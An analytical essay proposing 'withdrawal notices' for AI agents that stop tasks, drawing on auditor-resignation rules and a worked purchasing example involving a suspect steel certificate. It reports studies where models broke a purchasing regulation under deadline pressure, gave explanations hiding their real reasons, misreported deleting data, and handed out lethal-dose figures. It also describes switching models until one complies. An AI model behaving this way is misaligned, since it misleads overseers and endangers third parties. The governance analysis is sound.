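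DeFond and colleagues looked at what companies did after they switched auditors. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how long a machine will last. If a company spreads the $10 million cost of a machine over ten years instead of five, its annual expense falls from $2 million to $1 million and its profit rises by $1 million, though it has sold nothing more. An auditor may object but can't easily prove that the machine won't last ten years. US companies must disclose significant changes like this and their effect on profit, so researchers can find them.

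The study covered 1,809 auditor switches from 2004 to 2015 and compared the three years before each switch with the three years after. After a switch, companies were more likely to make discretionary changes to estimates that raised their profit, with the chance rising from 2 percent a year to about 4.5 percent. Changes that lowered profit did not become more common, and neither did changes forced on the company by outsiders such as courts and tax authorities. This counts against the idea that the increase comes from new auditors prompting a general review of estimates.

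Companies that made accounting changes that raised profit after switching auditors were more likely to restate their earnings downward later and less likely to receive a going-concern opinion, and their shares did worse. These companies tended to have switched in the fourth quarter or after a disagreement with the old auditor. Swisher Hygiene, a company in the sample, cut its 2011 depreciation expense by $1.6 million by assuming its assets would last longer. The SEC later charged the company with fraudulent accounting in six other areas for that year.

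This is fairly good evidence that some companies find a more accommodating auditor, though the practice looks uncommon. An extra 2.5 percentage points a year over three years comes to about 7 or 8 additional changes for every 100 switches, and some of those may have been justified. The study would miss companies that shopped for an auditor who would accept other kinds of accounting, such as a more generous rule for recording sales.

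The new auditor knows less about the business than the old one did, so managers may have fooled it into accepting an estimate that the old one would have challenged. DeFond and colleagues could not distinguish auditors that were fooled from those that cooperated knowingly. Investors end up with unreliable accounts in both cases, but a rule that makes companies disclose their consultations with a new auditor does not address cases where the auditor was deceived.

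### Who checks the disclosures?

That rule is also hard to enforce. If Harrow's finance chief asks Marlow over lunch whether it would accept his revenue figures, both companies have a reason to keep quiet, and Pell may never find out. DeFond and colleagues contrast this with disagreements, where the old auditor knows what happened and has its reputation to protect if the company lies.

The SEC does act against companies that omit required information from their 8-Ks. JD Supra describes a case against ten companies that allegedly failed to report financing agreements and sales of unregistered shares, which the form covers separately from auditors. Investigators can detect such omissions by finding a signed contract or an increase in the number of shares. But to prove that a company falsely denied a disagreement with its auditor, the SEC may have to establish what two people said on the phone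 and whether the auditor would have mentioned the subject in its report.

Burks suggests an easier check, in which the SEC would ask about dismissals in the letters it already sends to companies about their financial statements. It did so at least once, in 2010, when it asked a company called Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. Blue Wave replied that the firm had misled it about its expertise, that the partner was "vague and unhelpful," and that its main contact was still a student. It had kept the auditor longer than it wanted because its annual report was due. None of this suggests false accounts, so a fuller explanation would have helped Blue Wave as well as its investors. The SEC publishes these letters and the replies, so a former auditor could read the company's explanation and object if it was untrue.

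## How could others recognise and understand an AI agent's withdrawal?

When an auditor leaves, the company has to file a notice that outsiders know where to find, although it can mislabel the departure. An AI agent that stops work leaves only the record its software happens to produce. The people affected may never see that record, and a withdrawal can look the same in it as a finished job or a crash.

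Developers could fix much of this with a withdrawal notice, a structured record of when and why an agent stopped work on a task. The rules for departing auditors suggest what the notice should contain and who should receive it, and the failures of those rules suggest mistakes to avoid.

### What happens now when an agent stops

Many AI agents rely on a language model that another company runs. The agent's software sends the model a request and gets back a reply, with a label for why the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven of these labels for its Claude models. Six cover ordinary events, such as finishing normally, reaching a length limit or calling a tool, and the seventh is "refusal."

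According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, that label appears when a safety classifier, an automated filter, intervenes. If the model itself declines, its objection arrives as ordinary text. A program that checks only the label would therefore treat the model's own refusal, the kind most like an auditor's resignation, as completed work.

Developers can easily miss even the labelled refusals. They arrive as successful responses, so a system that checks for errors won't detect them, and a refused request in a large batch comes back marked "succeeded." In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a session goes idle after a refusal, and its stop reason can be the same as for a normal finish. The developer has to check a second field to tell the difference, and that field can be empty.

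Silence is also an ambiguous sign of withdrawal. Anthropic warns that a model sometimes returns an empty reply labelled as a normal finish, typically because it has treated its turn as complete after using a tool. Some Claude models can close an abusive chat in Anthropic's consumer app. The user can then see that the chat is over and start another, but a supplier waiting for an agent's next message gets no such notice.

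OpenAI records why a response is incomplete and distinguishes length limits from a content filter. Its format also makes a refusal a distinct type of content, as OpenRouter's *OpenAIResponsesRefusalContent* shows, so software can recognise one. However, the explanation is free text, and someone would have to read the example, "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request," to learn that it gives no reason.

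Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five fixed categories for classifier refusals: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Each refusal also has a field for a short explanation that people can read. The category and explanation are both left blank if the refusal fits no named category.

A developer can count refusals by category, much as researchers group auditor departures using Item 304. But the categories describe the subject of a request, so an agent that stopped because a supplier's document looked forged would have no obvious category to use. Anthropic also warns that harmless work can trigger several of the filters, so a category doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

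### When agents deal with other agents

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a set of shared message formats that lets one company's agent give a task to another's. Google released it in April 2025, and more than 150 organizations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The agent that assigns a task can follow the task's status but can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

In A2A, a task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "rejected" as the agent deciding not to perform the task, either at the start or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed." This is the closest thing in A2A to an auditor's resignation. But the label covers both "can't" and "won't", so an agent without the right tool reports the same state as one that objects to a forgery. The status also has a time and an optional message, but no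 standard field for the reason.

Companies don't all use the label "rejected" in the same way. Corti, which provides AI agents for healthcare, says in its *Task lifecycle* documentation that "rejected" means the customer has run out of credits or set up the agent incorrectly. Over one of Corti's two types of connection, customers see "failed" instead, with a message describing the problem. Hospital software that checked only the task's state couldn't distinguish a lack of credits from a crash or an objection.

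The label also depends on which side stops. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote and then withdraws, it would cancel the task it had assigned. The supplier would see "canceled," as it would if the manufacturer had changed its mind. Two protocols for online purchases, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP, 2026), also provide a way to cancel a checkout. The seller learns from a cancellation that it has lost the sale, but not whether the buyer, the agent or a technical fault was responsible.

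### Whose agent is it?

A supplier can learn little from an AI agent's withdrawal unless it knows whom the agent was working for. Riedl and Desai call this the disclosure problem in *AI Agents and the Law*. They argue that computer scientists usually consider only the user and the agent, whereas agency law, which governs people who act for others, also protects the third party. The third party needs to know whom the agent represents to decide whether to do business.

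Existing systems identify an agent's software more clearly than they identify its principal. An A2A agent publishes a card with its name and version, and Google Cloud lists optional fields for its provider and a digital signature. The card has no dedicated field for the principal. Purchasing agents that use Shopify's checkout service must link to their profile in every request and may sign their messages. A signature can show which system sent a withdrawal notice, but not whether the notice is true.

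The company that operates the agent may have its own interests. Riedl and Desai give the example of a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450 because its operator has a deal with the second seller. The user may never learn of the lower price. An operator could abuse withdrawals similarly by having its agent drop a supplier over a supposed problem with a document and switch to one of the operator's partners. A withdrawal notice should therefore name both the operator and the principal.

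Principals may have trouble recognising an AI agent's withdrawal themselves. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

### Refusals with reasons, and a way to override them

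Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal on refusals in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They argue that a machine should be able to refuse a command only if it can justify the refusal, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals because machines make mistakes. Their position paper sketches a design but reports no tests.

In the design, a machine checks whether it can carry out a command, whether doing so is safe, whether it breaks a legal or ethical norm, and whether it is a good use of its time. The justification depends on which check fails. A machine that can't do the task gives a record of what it tried and what happened. One that refuses on safety grounds gives a safety analysis, and one that objects to breaking a rule cites the rule and the reason for it.

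| Ground for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The machine can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Poor use of the machine's time | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues would let users accept a danger to themselves but not a danger to nearby workers, who haven't agreed to it. A user who overrides a refusal must show they have the authority to do so and must accept liability for the result. If the machine has objected to breaking a rule, the user and the machine must also discuss the objection before the override.

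Allowing users to override an agent's refusal to break the law is more controversial. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think a person who understands the violation and accepts liability should be able to insist. One of their examples is a robot taxi whose passenger forces it to make an illegal U-turn on the way to the hospital. But Riedl and Desai write that a principal's authority "never supersedes the law." Proposals for "law-following" AI would likewise have agents refuse illegal instructions, even from the people they work for.

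The U-turn is easy to sympathise with because the passenger has a good reason to hurry and the street may be empty. A business purchase can endanger people who know nothing about it. If a buyer accepts liability for a faulty pump part, an injured worker may have someone to sue, but accepting liability doesn't prevent the injury.

### What the auditor rules suggest

The suggestions from here on come from comparing agents with auditors, not from the researchers above.

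Item 304 covers auditor dismissals as well as resignations. If only an agent's own withdrawal produced a notice, a principal could avoid one by canceling the task first, just as a company can dismiss an auditor that is about to resign. So every task that ends early after contact with an outsider should leave a short record of who or what ended it: the agent, the principal, the operator or a technical fault. A full notice is needed only if the agent had raised a concern, even if the principal then canceled the task.

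Software can also record an agent's concern as soon as it comes up, whereas an auditor's unspoken doubts never become a reportable event.

**Fixed reasons.** A short list would be enough for most cases:

- The agent lacks a tool, permission or information.
- It has reached a limit on time or money.
- The task could endanger someone.
- The agent suspects an illegal act or a false document.
- It can't rely on what its principal has told it.
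- The instruction goes beyond its authority.

Each reason needs a second label showing whether the agent suspects the problem or has confirmed it, a distinction that Item 304 also makes. The agent should also be required to write "none" in the notice if it had no concern. Otherwise, readers would have to interpret its silence, as investors do when a company discloses no reportable events.

A fixed list of reasons won't help if agents use it carelessly. Companies often fill their auditor disclosures with boilerplate, and a language model can produce boilerplate much faster than a lawyer. Each reason should therefore come with at least one specific fact that someone can check.

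An agent doesn't need four business days to give notice. It could do so within seconds, which helps an overseer who needs to stop a payment. But no person will have checked an accusation that reaches a supplier that quickly. The agent should immediately send the overseer the full notice and tell the supplier only that work has stopped. A person could then have two business days to decide what else to tell the supplier.

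Under Item 304, the company gives its account first, and the auditor can only respond to it. A withdrawing agent could instead go first, sending its statement straight to the overseer. The principal could add its own account but not edit the agent's.

British auditors already write their own statements but have rarely used them to disclose concerns. Commercial pressure could similarly lead AI agents to disclose few concerns. A software company might lose customers if its agents often raised awkward concerns, and it could respond by making the agents less likely to raise them.

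**Notice to a successor.** A new auditor must ask the old one why it left, but an agent's replacement can start almost immediately and may not be told that it had a predecessor. For example, when Anthropic's classifier refuses a request, developers can have the system automatically try the same request on up to three fallback models, in an order they set.

Anthropic has a reasonable purpose for this. It says it sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do, so a less capable model may be able to answer safely. The reply identifies the model that declined, the model that answered and the category of the refusal, if there was one. This is more open than Item 304, which doesn't cover audit firms that a company consults but doesn't hire.

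However, later replies in the same conversation often don't include the handoff record. For about an hour after a fallback, the system usually sends new requests straight to the model that accepted, so no model declines and there is no new handoff to record. The usage data still shows that a fallback model answered.

A manager who used the same method to find an agent that would accept a suspicious document would be much closer to opinion shopping. A withdrawal notice should therefore stay attached to the task and list every agent that has tried it. The next agent could still disagree with the first, but it would know about the problem.

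### A suspected forgery

Tarn Pumps is an imaginary manufacturer that uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent is negotiating with a supplier, Orrin Steel, for 400 flanges, the steel rings that join sections of high-pressure pipe. Orrin sends a laboratory certificate as evidence that its batch of steel is strong enough. The agent looks up the certificate number in the laboratory's public register and finds that the certificate is for a different batch.

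Orrin may have forged the certificate, or received a forged one from the mill that made the steel. A clerk may have mistyped a digit, or the register may be out of date. On Tuesday at 11:05 the agent reports the mismatch to Tarn's purchasing manager, who has a production line waiting. At 13:50 he tells it to place the order anyway, and it withdraws two minutes later.

The principal is Tarn, represented here by the purchasing manager. The overseer is Tarn's compliance officer, who doesn't report to him. The last three columns show what each party should see.

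| Field | Entry in the notice | Manager | Compliance officer | Orrin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy 400 steel flanges from Orrin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 3.2, operated by Calder Software for Tarn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ended by | The agent, Tuesday, 13:52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ground | Suspected false document, not confirmed | Yes | Yes | "A document needs confirmation" |
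| Evidence | The register lists certificate 7714 under another batch | Yes | Yes | Certificate number only |
| Not checked | Typing error; outdated register | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warning and reply | Manager warned at 11:05; told agent to proceed at 13:50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| State of the work | No order placed and no money sent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needed to resume | Laboratory confirms the certificate directly to the compliance officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

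The compliance officer needs every field, including what the agent didn't check. Without that entry, she might take a mismatched number as proof of forgery. The exchange with the manager shows that he knew about the problem, which she couldn't learn from the certificate alone.

The manager sees the full notice because he may know of an innocent explanation. If the agent suspected the manager of supplying the certificate, the compliance officer should see the notice first, so that the manager couldn't destroy evidence. In a small company the manager may also be the overseer, and a notice about his conduct would go only to him. Calder could keep a copy in such cases, but Tarn would have to agree in advance to let an outside company store its business records.

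### What to tell the supplier

Orrin needs to know that it has no order, so that it can sell the flanges to someone else. It also deserves a chance to correct a mistake. If the notice identifies the certificate, an honest supplier can ask the laboratory to confirm it. The notice should leave out the mismatch in the register, because a forger could use that information to choose a better number next time. The confirmation has to come directly from the laboratory, because a forger could fake that too.

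The notice avoids the word "forged" because an agent can be fairly accurate and still accuse many honest suppliers. Suppose 2 percent of certificates are forged, and an agent flags 90 percent of the forged ones and 3 percent of the genuine ones. Out of 10,000 certificates, it flags 180 forged and 294 genuine ones. More than six in ten of the suppliers it suspects have done nothing wrong. They can answer a request to confirm a document with a phone call, but they could lose a good deal of business if an accusation reached their other customers.

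The manager's reply stays inside Tarn. Riedl and Desai describe the duty of loyalty in agency law as requiring an agent's actions in that role to be for the principal's benefit. Sending a supplier the company's internal arguments would be hard to reconcile with that duty, and Orrin doesn't need them to get its certificate confirmed.

Deciding what to tell Orrin is harder if the agent withdraws because of something Tarn has done. Suppose Tarn told the agent to lie about which country the flanges were going to. Orrin might break export law if it sold them, so it has a strong interest in knowing. But the agent may have misunderstood the instruction, and its message could ruin Tarn's relationship with a supplier for no good reason.

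In that case, Orrin should see that the agent ended the task, but not why. The compliance officer would then decide whether the law or a danger to someone required Tarn to say more. The notice must not give Orrin a false reason, such as a lack of budget, because Orrin might believe it and then sell the flanges to Tarn through another channel.

### Can the manager insist?

Under the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, the answer depends on how the agent classifies the problem, because the same facts fall under two rows of the table with opposite answers. Using a forged certificate is illegal, so the manager could override the refusal by accepting liability. But a weak flange could also burst and injure someone at a customer's plant, and the manager can't override a refusal based on danger to others.

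If both rows fit, the stricter one should apply, because the people near the pipe have had no say in the manager's decision. The compliance officer could still clear the order if the laboratory confirmed the certificate. This wouldn't really be an override, because the reason for refusing would no longer exist.

If the manager starts a second agent on Wednesday to buy the same flanges, that agent should receive the notice before it contacts Orrin. It might find that two digits in the certificate number had been swapped, and then complete the purchase. The record would show how it resolved the first agent's concern. If it bought the flanges without checking, the compliance officer could see that too.

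### Would incident-reporting laws cover it?

Tarn's notice would probably not have to go to any AI regulator. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and policing but not ordinary purchasing. The agent also stopped before anyone had bought a flange, so its withdrawal led to none of these harms.

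California's SB 53 is narrower still. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. A suspicious steel certificate falls far short of that threshold, and the duty to report would fall on the company that developed the model, not on Tarn.

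The EU law could still require providers to report some withdrawals. If an agent helped run a city's water supply and its decision to stop caused a long outage, the provider might have to report a serious incident. Both laws focus mainly on harm from AI systems, so they can cover a withdrawal that causes damage but have no general provision for one that prevents it. Other laws, such as those on product safety or fraud, might require Tarn to report a forged certificate, but they would apply equally if a human buyer had found it.

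## What would make an AI agent's withdrawal believable?

Tarn Pumps' compliance officer can read the purchasing agent's withdrawal notice in full and still not know whether to believe it. The agent may have misread the laboratory's register. It may also stop over harmless certificates so often that another stop is weak evidence of a problem. Outsiders take an auditor's resignation seriously partly because the auditor loses money by leaving. An AI agent loses no money by stopping, so outsiders need other reasons to believe it.

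### How often is a stop a mistake?

Suppose companies give an agent 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are unlawful, and the agent withdraws from 80 of those because it suspects something illegal. How strongly a withdrawal suggests that a task is unlawful then depends on how often the agent also withdraws from the 9,900 lawful tasks.

| Share of lawful tasks it stops on | Correct stops | Mistaken stops | Chance that a stopped task is unlawful |
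|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

The likelihood ratio is 8 in the first row, 80 in the second and 800 in the third. Catching more unlawful tasks would raise the agent's credibility much less. If the agent in the second row caught all 100, the chance would rise only from 45 to 50 percent.

A withdrawal by the same agent is also less believable at a more honest company. If only 0.1 percent of tasks are unlawful, a task that the agent in the second row withdraws from has a 7 percent chance of being unlawful.

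Some refusals carry no information about the person who asked. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its written policy for how Claude models should behave, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. For the most dangerous tasks, Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use its help to harm others. That policy may be sensible, but Claude would refuse all 1,000 users alike, so a refusal is equally likely whether or not the user is malicious (a likelihood ratio of 1). In a withdrawal notice, an agent should therefore state whether it would refuse the task for anyone or found something suspicious.

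### A test of 208 conversations

*AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) provides a little evidence on how often a real model stops when it shouldn't. Mehta, an independent researcher, wrote 24 scripts of five to eight user messages and used them in 208 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude had a tool for ending the conversation in 96 of these, and the other 112 served as a comparison. Mehta sent every message regardless of Claude's replies, unless Claude ended the conversation. Claude's instructions allowed it to leave as a last resort after persistent abuse or harmful requests, or if the user asked it to, but not if the user might be at risk of self-harm.

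| Situation | Conversations Claude ended |
|---|---|
| User asks Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Repeated harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Pointless repetition | 2 of 8 |
| Ordinary frustration | 2 of 12 |
| Verbal abuse | 0 of 16 |
| Demands for obedience | 0 of 12 |
| Emotional dependency | 0 of 12 |
| Distress | 0 of 8 |

Claude mistakenly stopped 2 of 12 conversations with frustrated users, or 17 percent, but with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. It correctly stayed in all the conversations with dependent and distressed users. Counting those too, it mistakenly stopped 2 of 32, or about 6 percent.

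Claude was therefore about eight times as likely to stop after repeated harmful requests as in conversations where it should have stayed. That matches the likelihood ratio in the first row of the invented example, where the chance of illegality after a withdrawal is only 7 percent. But Mehta chose difficult conversations, and users rarely plead with a purchasing agent to stay, so mistaken stops may be much rarer in routine work.

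The test also shows how an agent can miss a reason to stop. In two of the conversations with repeated harmful requests, Claude supplied the information and never used the tool. One user claimed to be a medical student and asked for the lethal doses of five common painkillers. Claude gave a table of them and repeated it on request. Mehta concludes that the tool only acts on a judgment the model has already made, so it does nothing when the model misclassifies the request.

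Claude's replies became slightly more conciliatory when it had the tool, although an overseer might expect an agent to become firmer before it withdraws. On a five-point scale of appeasement, the replies scored 0.47 points higher under verbal abuse and 0.44 points higher under repeated harmful requests. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 gave these scores, so they are less reliable than the count of conversations ended.

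### What happens when a rule is weakly enforced?

An agent can recognise a rule and still decide that breaking it is worthwhile. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models advised employees of an imaginary company on buying toner cartridges. Each model had to recommend one of five sellers. The cheapest charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week. The models were told to care about cost and delivery times, but also learned of a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. The experiment varied the wording of the regulation, the penalty and the pressure on the model, with 25 runs of each version.

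When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified sellers and mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models chose a certified seller every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent. The fine equaled what the company would save by breaking the rule, and if the chance of being caught were 10 percent, the expected fine would be only $240.

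Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centers, where more parents picked up their children late after the centers introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. The paper calls the effect substantial in all the models, but with the "requires" wording, five of the 12 models still complied every time.

Deadlines had a stronger effect. In another version, the instructions mentioned the regulation in softer terms, along with the small fine, and an employee said the order was urgent. No model complied with the regulation more than 9 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. The table gives compliance rates for six of the models.

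| Model | "Requires," no fine | "Requires," small fine | Softer wording, small fine, deadline, told to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

The softer wording didn't clearly require a certified seller, so some of these choices may not have been plain violations. The percentages also leave out runs in which a model named no seller, including any in which it refused to recommend one. The experiment therefore measures how often models that chose a seller went along with a doubtful purchase, but not how often models would have withdrawn from one.

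Still, it suggests that the agent in the invented example wouldn't always stop on 80 percent of unlawful tasks. If a deadline cut that rate to 8 percent and left its mistaken stops at 1 percent, the chance that a withdrawal involved an unlawful task would fall from 45 percent to 7 percent, and the agent would go ahead with 92 of the 100 unlawful tasks. Outsiders may also be able to provoke or suppress a withdrawal through the material they give an agent.

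### Who has something to lose?

Human agents behave well partly because they would suffer if they didn't. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law depends on this self-interest. A broker who cheats a client can lose money, reputation and sometimes freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability can't make it more careful.

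In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents to meet them. This approach doesn't depend on the agent fearing punishment. They also support holding an agent's principal liable, but warn that this can be a weak safeguard in government, where legal immunity often protects officials.

An agent could also be more candid than an auditor because it has no fees to protect. But the company that operates it does. If Calder Software's agents often hold up Tarn's orders, Tarn may find another supplier of agents. Calder's willingness to run that risk is some reason to trust its agents in general. It isn't evidence about Orrin's certificate, because Calder chose how cautious to make its agents before anyone had seen the certificate. An auditor, by contrast, decides whether to give up a particular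 client after examining that client's books.

Calder would have more of a reputation to protect if it published how often its agents stop by mistake. It would also have to publish how often they miss unlawful tasks, because an agent could avoid mistaken stops by never stopping at all. Both figures should apply to a named version of the agent and include results from tests under deadlines and orders from managers.

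Useful figures require many tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent stops on fewer than 1 percent of lawful tasks, a tester needs about 300 such tasks with no mistaken stops. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Missed violations are harder to measure because 1,000 ordinary tasks would include only about ten unlawful ones, so the tester would have to invent more and make them realistic. Okamoto and colleagues set theirs in an ordinary workplace chat to reduce the chance that the models would recognise a test and behave differently.

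Cheong and colleagues want independent outsiders to set the testing procedures so that developers can't choose only the tests their systems pass. Otherwise, published rates could be as selective as other advertising.

**Penalties for concealment.** The manager at Tarn has more to fear from the law than his agent does, so a penalty for hiding a withdrawal notice could influence him, but it would have to be large. If hiding a notice saves him $20,000 and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, any penalty below $400,000 still leaves him better off, on average, for hiding it.

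A court could also hold missing records against the company that should have kept them. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that controls the relevant evidence, and note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes presumptions that serve a similar purpose. If a flange burst and Tarn couldn't produce its agent's records, for example, the court could presume that the agent had raised a concern. Tarn would then have a reason to keep the records even if nobody could prove that it had deleted any.

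Either rule could backfire, because the easiest way to comply is to buy an agent that rarely gives warnings. Penalties for concealment therefore need to come with independent tests of how many unlawful tasks an agent misses.

### Would a second agent's opinion help?

If two audit firms examined a company separately and both refused to work for it, an investor would have good reason to worry. Two copies of the same AI model are much less independent because they have the same training. If a harmless feature of a certificate misleads one copy, it will probably mislead the other.

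When the agent that stops on 80 percent of unlawful tasks and 1 percent of lawful ones withdraws, there is a 45 percent chance that the task is unlawful. If a second agent with the same error rates made independent mistakes and also stopped, the chance would rise to about 98 percent. If the second agent were instead a copy that stopped on 95 percent of the unlawful tasks and 80 percent of the lawful ones on which the first had stopped, its withdrawal would raise the chance only to 49 percent.

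Anthropic's policy describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it similar messages. That is a good reason for Claude to consider those messages together, but it also means that one mistaken judgment could affect thousands of tasks. A hundred withdrawals over the same kind of certificate might look like evidence of widespread forgery even if they all came from one error.

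Copies of a model don't always give the same answer to the same request. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified seller in about a third of its runs under the small fine. Running a model several times can show how consistently it reaches a conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is right. A model from another developer should be a better check, though it may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar training data.

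People who didn't build or operate the agent could investigate a random sample of its withdrawals. In the invented example, about 45 of every 100 should turn out to involve something unlawful. If reviewers found only ten in 100, overseers would have reason to trust the next withdrawal less.

Reviewers should check completed tasks as well, because a task that went ahead leaves no withdrawal notice. About 0.2 percent of completed tasks in the example are unlawful, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about one. It would make sense to check expensive purchases, new suppliers and rushed orders more often.

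Asking a model to double-check its recommendation can catch some errors before a person has to investigate. When an employee did this in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, models that had chosen a certified seller usually kept their answer, and models that hadn't chosen one often changed theirs. GLM 4.7 Flash, however, easily gave up good answers and kept bad ones. A reviewer can get new evidence about the certificate by phoning the laboratory, but not by asking the same model again.

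### Switching models until one complies

A principal that doesn't like one agent's answer can try another model. This is opinion shopping, but it takes only minutes, and no rule like Item 304 requires the principal to disclose it.

Suppose several models would each independently refuse a particular unlawful task 80 percent of the time. A manager who tries five has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that will comply. Independence makes a second refusal more convincing, but it also makes it easier for the manager to find a model that won't refuse.

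The manager may not need to experiment, because he could switch models. With the small fine and the "requires" wording, Grok 4.1 Fast always complied with the regulation, while Gemini 3 Flash usually didn't. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that choosing a model is a governance decision. At Tarn, that would mean the purchasing manager should need the compliance officer's approval to change models after a withdrawal.

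**Notice to the next agent.** A manager will find it harder to start over with a second agent if that agent is given the first one's withdrawal notice. But he could begin a new conversation, describe the purchase differently and leave the notice out. Tarn's purchasing system should therefore attach the notice to the supplier and the certificate number, so that it reappears whenever an agent tries to use them.

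The second agent might copy the first one's conclusion. The system could get a more independent view by having the second agent examine the certificate before reading the notice, as long as it reads the notice before placing an order.

**Tamper-evident records.** A notice is of little use if the manager can edit it. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each record and include it in the next record. If someone later changes Tuesday's record, its hash will no longer match the one stored in Wednesday's. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate every hash, so Tarn should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. The outsider could then detect a change without seeing Tarn's business records.

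Cheong and colleagues propose broader logs showing which company shaped an agent's behavior and when a provider's rules overrode the user's instructions. They note that developers designed most existing records to find software faults, not to settle legal responsibility. Such logs would help an overseer see whether an agent withdrew because of something at Tarn or because Calder had changed the agent's settings the night before. But a tamper-evident record can only show that nobody has altered it since the agent wrote it, and the agent could have written something false.

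### Can an overseer trust the stated reason?

An agent may report a false reason without intending to deceive. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which models' answers depended on irrelevant features such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. The models wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned these features.

Tarn's agent could write that it stopped because the certificate number didn't match the register, when it was actually reacting to the manager's insistence on speed. An overseer can test the stated reason by rerunning copies of the agent in a test system and changing one fact at a time, which investors can't do with an auditor's resignation. Suppose the agent stops in 18 of 20 runs with the mismatched number. If it still stops in 17 of 20 when the number matches, the mismatch probably wasn't the main reason. If it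 stops in only one, the mismatch probably was the main reason.

Okamoto and colleagues' findings on what agents disclose are somewhat reassuring. They classified 6,743 recommendations that broke the rule and found that the model at least mentioned the rule in 94.5 percent of them. Three models, from Mistral, Z.ai and Moonshot, left it out in 11 to 15 percent of their violations. Mentioning a rule doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is accurate, but it gives an overseer something to search for.

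Developers' policies also limit what overseers can see. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, users and developers don't see a model's hidden reasoning, except possibly in summary. OpenAI hides this reasoning because it may contain content that breaks the company's policies and because competitors could benefit from it. The *Model Spec* does tell models to say so explicitly when they can't fulfill an instruction.

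thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a similar passage from Anthropic's policy. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself if it considers this prudent, but it should be open about the fact that it isn't helping. That is reasonable when an explanation would help someone get around a safeguard. An overseer who has to decide whether to stop a payment needs more.

The most useful part of a withdrawal notice is therefore evidence that someone can check without trusting the agent. If the laboratory's register lists certificate 7714 under another batch, Tarn has a problem regardless of why the agent stopped.

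The same caution applies to what the agent reports about its actions. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Tarn's notice records that the agent placed no order and sent no money. Those entries should come from the purchasing and payment systems, not from the agent's own report.

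### Should an agent report outside its principal's organization?

If the overseer ignores a withdrawal, or is part of the wrongdoing, an agent could in principle send its evidence to a regulator. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that agents should be able to do this under strict rules. Their main case is an agent that reports the organization that made or deployed it. Such organizations know far more than users or regulators about what their systems do. For example, earlier studies found websites collecting data from visitors who hadn't consented. An agent in the consent software could warn the company first, then an auditor, and finally users and regulators if nothing changed.

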